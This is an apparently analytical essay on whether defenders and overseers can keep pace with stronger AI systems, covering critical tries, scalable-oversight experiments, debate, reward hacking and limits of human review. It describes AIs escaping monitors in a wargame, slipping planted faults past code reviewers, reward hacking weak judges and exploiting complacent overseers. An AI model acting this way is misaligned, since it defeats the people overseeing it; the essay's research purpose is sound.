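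Carlsmith calls the region above the danger threshold, beyond the sweet spot, the "spicy zone". He expects that people who build superintelligent agents will have to enter it at some point, because he doubts that limiting an AI's options can work at every level of capability. Strong defenders still help there, because an AI that could win only by one difficult route, with the cooperation of many others, needs a much stronger motive to try than one that could win easily in a dozen ways.

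Three doubts seem most basic to Carlsmith: people may be unable to tell whether AIs are doing good safety work, AIs that want power may sabotage that work in particular, and any AI good enough to help may already be good enough to take over. He also worries that the skills needed for AI research will arrive well before those needed for safety work, leaving little time for the safety loop to start. Leahy and colleagues, whom he quotes, think the strategy has its steps in the wrong order, since people would need aligned AIs before they could safely use AIs to solve alignment. As Carlsmith understands them, MIRI's leaders go further and want people to stop, find ways to enhance human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result.

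The objection about order is strongest against plans that rely on AIs for the hardest parts of alignment research, where a bad answer can look good. It is weaker against using AIs to repair software or design disease tests. People can check whether a test detects a virus without knowing the goals of the AI that designed it.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made a different criticism, asking whose safety range the picture describes, since each developer has its own and humanity's survival depends on all of them. The range also depends on whether it means what a company could do if it did everything right or what a real company, with deadlines and office politics, will do. Carlsmith replied that he had noted these complications in an earlier essay and left them out for simplicity. They matter for the danger threshold, though, because strong defenses outside a company, such as a bank's repaired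 systems, help against an AI from any developer, including a careless one.

### Trying a defense only once

Even if people agree on all this and start building defenses, Yudkowsky doubts they can find out in time whether those defenses work. His main example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929.

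The French had learned from the First World War. They supplied the forts by underground railway, so that an enemy couldn't easily cut them off, and even gave them air conditioning. Planners had thought carefully about the gaps in the line. One was the Ardennes, a heavily forested region. French commanders calculated that a German army under French air attack would need at least three days to get through it, and more likely a week, which would leave time to bring up troops.

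In May 1940 the German army attacked through the Ardennes. It had planned how to cross the forest quickly, and its air force kept French bombers away during the crossing. France fell, and by then it was too late to build the missing forts, which could have been started in 1929. French commanders had also ignored some war games that suggested the Germans might come that way.

Yudkowsky writes that a war contains many small tries, so an army can lose a skirmish and learn from it. That doesn't give the army several tries at the whole war. Similarly, defenders may repair thousands of security holes and stop hundreds of weak AIs, but their complete defense still faces its first really dangerous opponent only once.

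A plan to correct mistakes later can itself fail. Engineers designed the Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in the 1970s, to receive new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its aging battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. AI-assisted defenders who push a flawed repair to every computer at once could make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale.

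A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that in this example, Germany's plan was also a single try, and it worked. In a contest, both sides face an opponent they haven't fought under these conditions, so we can't tell who will win just from the fact that they get only one try. A hostile AI also has a first critical try. It has to guess how good the defenses are, and if it guesses wrong, people catch it and study what it did.

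People are at a disadvantage in this contest, however, because they may have to win it more than once. Another commenter, who expects several generations of AI in quick succession, notes that two critical tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, give people worse than even odds. If the two are independent, the chance of getting through both is 4/9, or about 44%. The same commenter says defenders could use very realistic tests to make a later try less of a first one. Redundancy, monitoring and rewards for AIs that cooperate could also make it less critical, since people might then survive a failure. Some of these measures raise the danger threshold, so that an AI that would have been beyond it no longer is.

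### How much weaker AIs can teach

Yudkowsky uses the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992, as an example of how careful preparation can fall short. NASA had earlier missions to learn from, excellent knowledge of physics, and laboratories that could imitate the conditions of space, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapors leaked past a valve over eleven months in zero gravity and then exploded when the engine restarted. A vacuum chamber on Earth couldn't reproduce eleven months of zero gravity. Yudkowsky thinks the step from weaker AIs to superintelligence is far larger than the step from the vacuum chamber to space.

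A commenter who is apparently Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, replied that this doesn't settle the disagreement. He accepts that there will be critical tries, but writes that the probability of an irreversible catastrophe at each level of capability depends heavily on what people have done with weaker AIs. They can study alignment on those AIs, use them to harden the world, and get as much useful research out of them as possible. How much this helps depends on how long people have the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how closely those AIs resemble the stronger ones. He credits another commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, with the point that the dispute is therefore about quantities. Both think Yudkowsky's historical examples can't supply those quantities for AI.

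Preparation can make a large difference. Suppose there are five levels to pass, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of passing all five is about 59%. It rises to about 77% if preparation halves the risk at every level, and to 95% if preparation cuts the risk at every level to 1%. These figures are invented, but all of them are consistent with everything Yudkowsky says about single tries. His point is therefore a reason to be careful, but it isn't enough to determine whether a given set of preparations will work.

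Defenders would also learn from premature takeover attempts. Besides an AI's fear of being replaced, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives other reasons to expect such attempts. An AI might overestimate its chances, or it might want something smaller than control of the world and try to take it. People will learn much less if the first AI willing to act is patient and judges its own strength accurately.

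Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that we can learn much about later steps from earlier ones. One commenter compares it with testing whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Safe explosions at a tenth and then a fifth of the planned size don't show that the full one is safe, unless there is some reason to expect trouble to appear gradually.

An AI that behaves well only while it is weak could mislead people about its goals, but a correct repair to a bank's software works whatever the attacker wants, and so does a stockpile of vaccine against the right disease. A stronger AI may find holes that nobody had thought of, but it can't use the ones already closed. Defenders can therefore rely more on their practice with weaker AIs when they build defenses like these than when they judge whether a particular AI is trustworthy. Overseers have to make that judgment, possibly about an AI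 more capable than they are.

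## How well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one

*Scalable oversight* means methods by which weaker people or AIs supervise stronger AIs. A good method raises *m* in the inequality *c* > *d* + *m*, because an AI then needs a bigger lead to get past its overseers. To estimate how much bigger, researchers have had small AI models check large ones and counted how often the small ones succeeded.

### From a gap in skill to odds

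Chess has a standard way to turn a gap in skill into odds. In the Elo system, each player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will beat the other. If the opponent's rating is *G* points higher, the weaker player's chance of winning, ignoring draws, is

1 / (1 + 10^(*G*/400)).

The lower-rated side's chance of winning falls from 50% with no gap to 24% with a gap of 200 points. At 400 points the formula gives 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, and at 800 points about 1%. The 10 and the 400 in the formula are conventions from chess. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change these chances.

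This fits the relative view, because the odds depend on how far ahead the stronger side is. But the formula has no threshold, and the weaker side's odds get steadily worse as the gap grows. An overseer also needs much better odds than a chess player does, because stopping a dangerous AI only half the time is nearly useless. To succeed 99% of the time, the overseer needs a rating about 800 points higher than the AI's.

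A weaker AI may still be able to oversee a stronger one, because the relevant rating measures its skill at checking, and checking may be much easier than getting past a check. If the rating measured general ability, oversight would be hopeless, since the overseer is by assumption weaker.

### Four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones, using 14 language models that ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models played each other in four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. Each model played both roles, and the researchers used the results to rate it in each game, once as overseer and once as the AI under oversight.

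They then compared these ratings with each model's general skill, as measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

They expected skill at a task to depend on general skill in three phases. Below some level, a model can't do the task at all, so slightly more general skill doesn't help. In the middle phase, each extra point of general skill adds a fixed number of points at the task, called the *slope*. Above some higher level, more general skill stops helping because the task can't be done any better. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw.

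They tested the idea with a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the three phases, levelling off once the models were good enough to find the winning method. A plateau like this could be very good for overseers, because if a checking job is simple enough for a weak overseer to do perfectly, a far more capable AI gains no advantage in that job from its extra ability.

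In Mafia, one of the four main games, five villagers act as the overseers and try to identify a sixth player who is secretly removing them one by one. They talk, then vote somebody out. Both sides played better as their general skill rose, but the villagers gained more from it.

In the debate game, two AIs argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third AI, the overseer, judged which was right. Judges did better as their general skill increased, but debaters did not. The researchers had expected this of the debaters, presumably because a more capable model argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one. The pattern was similar on three of the four sets of questions, but on the fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much.

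The third game was code review. One model inserted a fault into a program, and the overseer read the result and judged whether something was wrong with it. This was the only one of the four games in which the AI under oversight gained more from general skill than the overseer did. However, overseers began with a large advantage, and even the strongest models in the other role won barely more than half their games against the weakest overseers. More capable models won more because they more often produced a fault that worked, but they were no better at getting a working fault past the overseer. Their gain should therefore run out once a model can produce a working fault every time.

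The last was a wargame about a fictional company close to building artificial general intelligence. One model played the company's AI, which was trying to escape, and another played the monitor trying to stop it. A third narrated events and ruled on whether the AI had escaped after five simulated months. Models with more general skill were better monitors but hardly better at escaping. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers' online summary, instead describes a slow improvement for the escaping side, which is slightly less reassuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash narrated every game. If it couldn't distinguish a brilliant plan from an ordinary one, that would also make the escaping side's results look flat, so this is probably the weakest of the four results.

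The slopes matter for the relative view because they determine whether it is enough for overseers to keep pace with AIs in general skill. Suppose that in some task the AI gains one point for each point of general skill, while its overseer gains only half a point. They start evenly matched at the task, and then both gain 400 points of general skill. The general gap between them hasn't changed, but the overseer now trails by 200 points at the task and wins 24% of the time. If the slopes were swapped, it would win 76% of the time. A constant lag is therefore safe only in tasks where overseers benefit from progress at least as much as the AIs they check. By these measurements, overseers benefit less than AIs do in code review.

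### A chain of overseers

Even if a weak AI can't check a very strong one, it might be able to check one that is only a little stronger. Once people trust that AI, it could check the next, and so on up to the AI they want to use. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Several AI developers have similar plans. OpenAI, for example, announced in 2023 that it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability to help evaluate more capable systems.

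In a longer chain of AI overseers, the gap in ability at each link is smaller, so each check is more likely to succeed. But every check has to succeed, because an untrustworthy AI that passes becomes the next overseer. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is therefore the product of the chances for each link.

Engels and colleagues calculated how well such chains would do, using the slopes and starting points they had measured, but did not build any. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the best odds. The table gives their estimates for an AI whose general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

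| Game | Side that gained more from general skill | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Code review | AI under oversight | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Overseer | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, the best chain of debate judges is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. Debate looks far better than the other three games, but in those a player who acts at random almost never wins. The estimates get worse as the gap widens further. According to the online summary, they fall to about zero beyond roughly 1,000 points, though in debate zero can only mean that the judge does no better than a coin flip.

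These figures would alarm an engineer in most other industries. Engels and colleagues mention that American nuclear reactors must keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. They also point out that developers would repeat the oversight with each new generation of AI, so the risk accumulates.

### Why the task matters more than the number of steps

A simplified case shows where the poor odds come from. Suppose that both sides gain one task point for each point of general skill, and that the AI is 400 general points ahead of the first overseer. Call the overseer's *head start*, *h*, the number of points by which it would outrank an AI of the same general skill at this task. With *n* equal steps, the chance that every check succeeds is

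[1 / (1 + 10^((400/*n* − *h*)/400))]^*n*.

With no head start, a single check across the full 400-point gap succeeds 9.1% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point checks lowers the overall success rate to 5.8%, because each check succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed.

With a head start of 400 points, the first overseer and the final AI are evenly matched at the task, so a single check succeeds 50% of the time. With two checks, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each and wins each one 76% of the time, so both succeed 57.7% of the time. With three checks, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 55.7%. The table adds two other head starts.

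| Head start | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |

The odds change enormously down each column but hardly at all along each row, because an overseer without a head start is at a disadvantage at every link in the chain. Even when each AI checks one almost exactly as capable as itself, it wins only about half the time, so a chain of these checks soon fails.

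Extra steps help when the gap is large and the task already favors the overseer. If the AI is 1,200 points ahead and the task gives the overseer an 800-point head start, a single check succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of seven succeeds 83% of the time. With the same gap and no head start, a single check succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and any longer chain does worse. People who want to rely on a chain therefore need to find a task that favors the overseer before they choose how many checks to use.

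One way to make oversight easier for a weaker AI is to give it less to do. In *FormalJudge* (2026), researchers tested how well AI judges detect deception in records of what other AIs did, using four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model in both roles. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the AI they were judging grew, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. The researchers then had the judge only pick out simple facts from the record, and used a program that follows strict logical rules to work out what those facts implied. With that help, even the smallest judge caught the largest model's deceptions far more reliably than the best unaided judge did. This should work wherever people can write down exactly what counts as bad behavior. They can do that for some rules about money or file access, but hardly for whether research is honest.

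The calculations of Engels and colleagues also depend on some shaky measurements. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with today's much stronger ones. The study measures general skill by a chatbot's popularity in votes against other chatbots, which partly rewards a pleasant style. Its weakest and strongest models are only 274 points apart, so an estimate for a 400-point gap extends the lines beyond the observed range and assumes that neither side's performance levels off. The researchers acknowledge that the games are toy examples. They also instructed the models to be hostile, whereas a misaligned AI would have hostile aims of its own and perhaps long practice in pursuing them.

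In these games the overseer wins by catching the other AI. In a chain, though, a developer who catches a misaligned AI still has to align it before it can serve as the next overseer, and the calculation contains no estimate of how often that would work. On the other hand, it also leaves out what people would learn from the failures they catch. It is hard to know which omission matters more. I would treat the exact percentages as illustrations and put more trust in the arithmetic about head starts.

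### Debate with newer models

Debate tries to help a weaker overseer by having two strong AIs argue against each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AIs. They hoped that a judge too weak to work out an answer could still tell which of two arguments survives criticism from an equally capable opponent. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed.

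*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts mixed early results for debate. Short debates in 2022 didn't make judges more accurate, but debate beat consultancy in later experiments where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher reported 2024 results in which judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, which is the trend an overseer of increasingly strong AIs would want.

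Those experiments may overstate the benefits of debate, though. Debaters who can see a text hidden from the judge can help by quoting it, and the gains shrink when the judge can read everything. Many consultancy experiments also made the lone AI argue for a wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that this was the setup in which judges did worse than under debate.

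In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and one AI argued for an answer it had chosen itself. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, so the researchers could check whether each verdict was correct.

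Researchers compared debate with consultancy in five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that weighs right and wrong answers equally. The improvement came mostly from judges no longer accepting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference.

Two conditions explained which pairs of models gained from debate. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims for itself. In the failing pairs, the judges mostly stopped checking once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had checked the work in 67% to 82% under consultancy but only 16% to 31% under debate. The size of the gap between debater and judge didn't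 explain which pairs gained. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, against 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and still gained from the stronger model's criticism.

With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established. One of the gains halved, from 14 points to about 7, when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In an updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the condition as a minimum capability for the judge. If they are right, debate can help an overseer judge stronger AIs, but only if the overseer is capable enough to follow up a criticism.

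In these tests, a single criticism gave almost the whole benefit of debate, and further rounds of argument barely changed the verdicts. This fits the calculations for chains, where extra steps also did little once the main advantage was in place.

Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but mostly didn't help AI judges. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% before the debates to 90% after. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not do significantly better than a single AI judge.

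Very weak judges may do better when the AIs they oversee cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs that disagreed worked through their differences step by step and gave the judge the result. This raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but lowered the accuracy of stronger judges by about 3%. The researchers think weak judges find it easier to verify an agreed line of reasoning than to judge a clever debate. However, the judge has to place a lot of trust in the two AIs, since no opponent will warn it when both are wrong.

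### Training against a weaker judge

Training is harder on a judge than a single test, because the AI being trained gets thousands of attempts to find out what the judge will accept. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI learns to earn high scores without doing the task well, and a weak judge makes this easier.

In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge never changed and never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results. The model was slightly worse than the judge at the problems at first, but soon became better.

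When the judge worked alone, the model's scores kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the small gain because developers working on tasks without known answers can't see when training starts to do harm.

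The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The model learned to exploit it faster, but letting the model answer the critic's objections made up for much of the loss. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from such answers, but they tested judges at a single point in time and didn't train any models. Letting the model answer may be worthwhile mainly when the judge is very weak and the model keeps training against it.

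Debate worked only after the researchers capped criticisms at 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critic soon won almost every case by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The cap also keeps an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The researchers expect critics to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrain them. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, which they discuss, the critic also learned to mislead the judge, even as the answers improved.

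Kenton and colleagues also told the model to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction because correct answers were the easier way to win, though they call this a mild test compared with an AI that has learned to be deceptive. Mathematics is also a favorable subject because its answers are right or wrong. The researchers say the most important remaining test is on subjects without a clear truth to appeal to. These include much of the alignment research that people would most like to hand to AIs.

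According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using these oversight methods in production. Researchers are applying a different family of techniques, called AI control, to AI agents as the agents work. These techniques aim to limit the harm an AI can do even if it deliberately tries to subvert its overseers, but nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that they make a powerful and possibly misaligned AI safe to deploy.

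## When people cannot follow what the AIs report

Most of the experiments on scalable oversight ended when the overseer gave its verdict. In a company or a government, somebody then has to read the verdict, decide whether it is right and act on it. Even an excellent AI overseer would protect nobody if the people who receive its reports couldn't keep up with them or understand them.

### From an alarm to a decision

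Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. An AI overseer flags nine of the ten, along with one in every thousand harmless actions, so the security staff receive about 1,009 alarms. They have time to examine 100, which they pick at random. They recognize 80% of the harmful actions they examine, and their managers act in time on 80% of those. The company then stops about 0.6 harmful actions a day. The table shows the effect of each improvement on its own.

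| Improvement | Harmful actions stopped per day, out of ten |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| The overseer flags all ten harmful actions | 0.6 |
| Staff recognize every harmful action they examine | 0.7 |
| Staff examine twice as many alarms | 1.1 |
| The overseer raises a tenth as many false alarms | 5.3 |

A faster overseer would not help here, because most of the alarms already go unread. One that was better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones would help a lot. But even if it flagged all ten harmful actions and nothing else, the company would stop only 6.4 a day, because staff and managers would still make their usual mistakes. This is one reason defenders might benefit from only part of AI's progress. The company could let the overseer block actions without asking anyone, but then it would have to trust the overseer.

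Something similar has already happened in software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before it is added. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

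The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company's total volume tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving more without comment. As in the example, the amount of careful human attention stayed nearly fixed.

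The code didn't get visibly worse. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss many defects. The AI reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, which would support the relative view. But engineers usually reverse a change because something has visibly broken, so a fault that a hostile AI had planted for later use wouldn't show up in these figures.

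### Is checking easier than producing?

People would not have to keep pace with AIs if checking work took far less effort than doing it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano writes that verification is "much, much easier" than generation in virtually every field of research and development. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve and almost no time to check. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives an example from software. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if an AI points to a suspected bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

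In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that this would not help with an AI much smarter than its overseers. Such an AI would consider options that people would never think of, and its plans would take effect in the real world, which nobody fully understands. A plan powerful enough to save humanity would have to rely on things the AI had worked out and people had not, so people couldn't predict from their own knowledge what the plan would do. If they could predict all its effects, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. He compares the problem to showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold.

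He is right that people couldn't foresee everything such a plan would do, but they often use things safely without that understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it brought down fevers and had learned its common side effects. Yudkowsky's medieval readers could have switched on the air conditioner and felt the cold air, but they could not easily have discovered whether it also leaked a gas that would make them ill ten years later. A test can confirm an effect that people know to look for, but it is much less useful for ruling out effects nobody has thought of, and a hostile AI would hide the harm among those.

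*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the optimistic intuition that checking work is easier than doing it to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A password, for example, is hard to guess but easy to test. Many useful jobs are not like that. A customer who orders an app can see that it runs but can't easily tell whether it has a security hole.

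A checker doesn't have to judge every possible answer, though. If a program is too tangled to follow, the customer can reject it and ask for a simpler one. This works as long as a simpler version exists and the customer can wait for it. But a company that rejects everything it can't follow may fall behind a competitor that accepts whatever seems to work.

Christiano's evidence comes from fields where the people doing the work are mostly honest and about as able as the people checking it, so it may not carry over to a hostile and much smarter AI. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a single plan that would save the world, but under the relative view, defenders need thousands of smaller things, such as repaired programs and tests for new diseases. Yudkowsky could be right about the plan and Christiano about most of the smaller things. The danger threshold then depends on how much of the defense people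 can build from parts they know how to test.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the best test. People or AIs can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A reader who trusts Lean has to understand only the statement being proved, which may take a few lines, even if the proof runs to two hundred pages. The author's intelligence and motives don't matter unless the author has found a flaw in Lean itself.

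In early 2026, AIs attempted First Proof, a set of ten research-level maths problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. After experts had looked at its ten attempts, OpenAI thought at least five were probably right, but one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. A mathematician told Scientific American for *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the competing AIs together solved perhaps eight of the problems, but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some of the mistakes were deep inside tedious calculations, where a tired reader would miss them.

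OpenAI published a far larger batch on October 6, 2026. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and selected 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times notes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that mathematicians usually need months or even years to accept a major result.

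About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, that leaves more than 200 for human referees. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. Quick corrections are a good sign, but OpenAI's own checks had missed the error.

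Lean has limits even in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten earlier results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes them as formally checked. Experts who read OpenAI's paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without proper credit. Lean can't detect missing credit, because it only checks whether a conclusion follows.

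For defenders, the more serious limit is the statement being proved. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients by urgency, and an AI supplies one with a proof that the output is always in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, so the hospital also has to require that every patient on the original list appears exactly once in the sorted one. That is easy to add for a sorting program, but a complete statement of what an operating system should and shouldn't do might be as hard to write as the system. People who wanted to avoid reading the code would then have to read a description nearly as long.

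### Work that people judge by impression

A claim that an AI is trustworthy, or that a government should adopt some strategy, has no proof of this kind. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about alignment research because many people hope that AIs will do most of it. They argue that the research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgment. AIs could therefore produce a convincing but false case that a new system is safe, even if none was trying to deceive anyone.

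Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers have to test something related, such as whether the AI answers honestly, and then judge how much that reveals about its behavior when the stakes are real. Separate pieces of evidence may also rest on the same assumption. Suppose five studies all indicate that an AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is still one in five. Somebody who sees only the five conclusions can't tell whether the studies share an assumption.

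In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith expects conceptual alignment research to be harder to judge than experiments, because the main way to evaluate a conceptual idea is for people to think about it. As an example of experimental work, researchers at Anthropic defined ten specific failures, such as giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and chose a scoring metric and a small AI model for each. Anyone can see whether a proposed remedy improves the score. Carlsmith hopes, as he also explains in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, that AIs could first do a great deal of experimental work, including work on better ways to evaluate research, and that people could then use those methods on the conceptual part. This order seems sensible, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because somebody still has to decide whether good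 scores on small models mean anything for a much more capable one.

People who judge by impression are also losing one of their easiest clues, the quality of the writing. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that academic reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a long, thorough paper as a sign of thorough work. AI can now supply both with almost no effort, and one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing, and expects that AIs will eventually both write and review papers.

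### How people judge an AI's answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it undermines human overseers. They recruited 192 people online and asked each of them four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, questioned a chatbot, and then answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right, and the researchers had chosen questions so that its answer was right three times out of four.

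Participants were right 55% of the time by themselves and 71% after talking to the chatbot, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Those participants did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which is some support for debate between AIs, but they did no better overall.

In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their final accuracy was 74%. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they counted every true detail in an answer as support for its conclusion. Ten other people who did the research without seeing AI answers scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

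These results come from old models and people who knew little about the subjects, so they may understate what experts could do. But if an AI is far more capable than its overseers, even experts may be in the same position as these participants. Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than the people or the chatbot alone. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answers. That strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't.

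People also check less when they expect fewer mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on this, though its reviewers were apparently AI models, not people. They checked draft briefs for a client, and 30% of the drafts contained errors. When the researchers told them the true error rate, the reviewers looked at the source figures at least once in all 40 reviews. When the researchers told them the rate was 3%, the reviewers never looked at the source figures in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers corrected the mistake every time they looked up a line that exposed it. If people behave the same way, an AI that has been right for months could get a serious error past them without any skill at deception.

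Human mistakes would do more damage if developers trained an AI on people's approval. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so an AI that learns to please them learns to exploit those errors. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to exploit the errors of its weak AI judge.

### Making limited attention go further

When there are too many reports to read, an AI can summarize them, but readers can't see what a summary leaves out, so they depend on the AI that wrote it. If an AI points to a particular flaw, people have something they can check. At two computer science conferences in 2026, STOC and ICML, authors could have an AI tool review their papers. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 35.4% of theory-paper authors said the tool had found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Those authors knew their papers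 thoroughly, though. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, and it did not improve their accuracy. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help.

Another remedy is to examine a small random sample very closely. Under a rule in *Counting the Bandages*, people who can accept an error rate of *q* should see roughly 3/*q* clean audits of a kind of task before they stop reviewing it. This is because if the true error rate were *q*, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row would be about *e*^(−*qn*), which is 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. An acceptable rate of 1% therefore requires 300 clean audits, and one in 10,000 requires 30,000.

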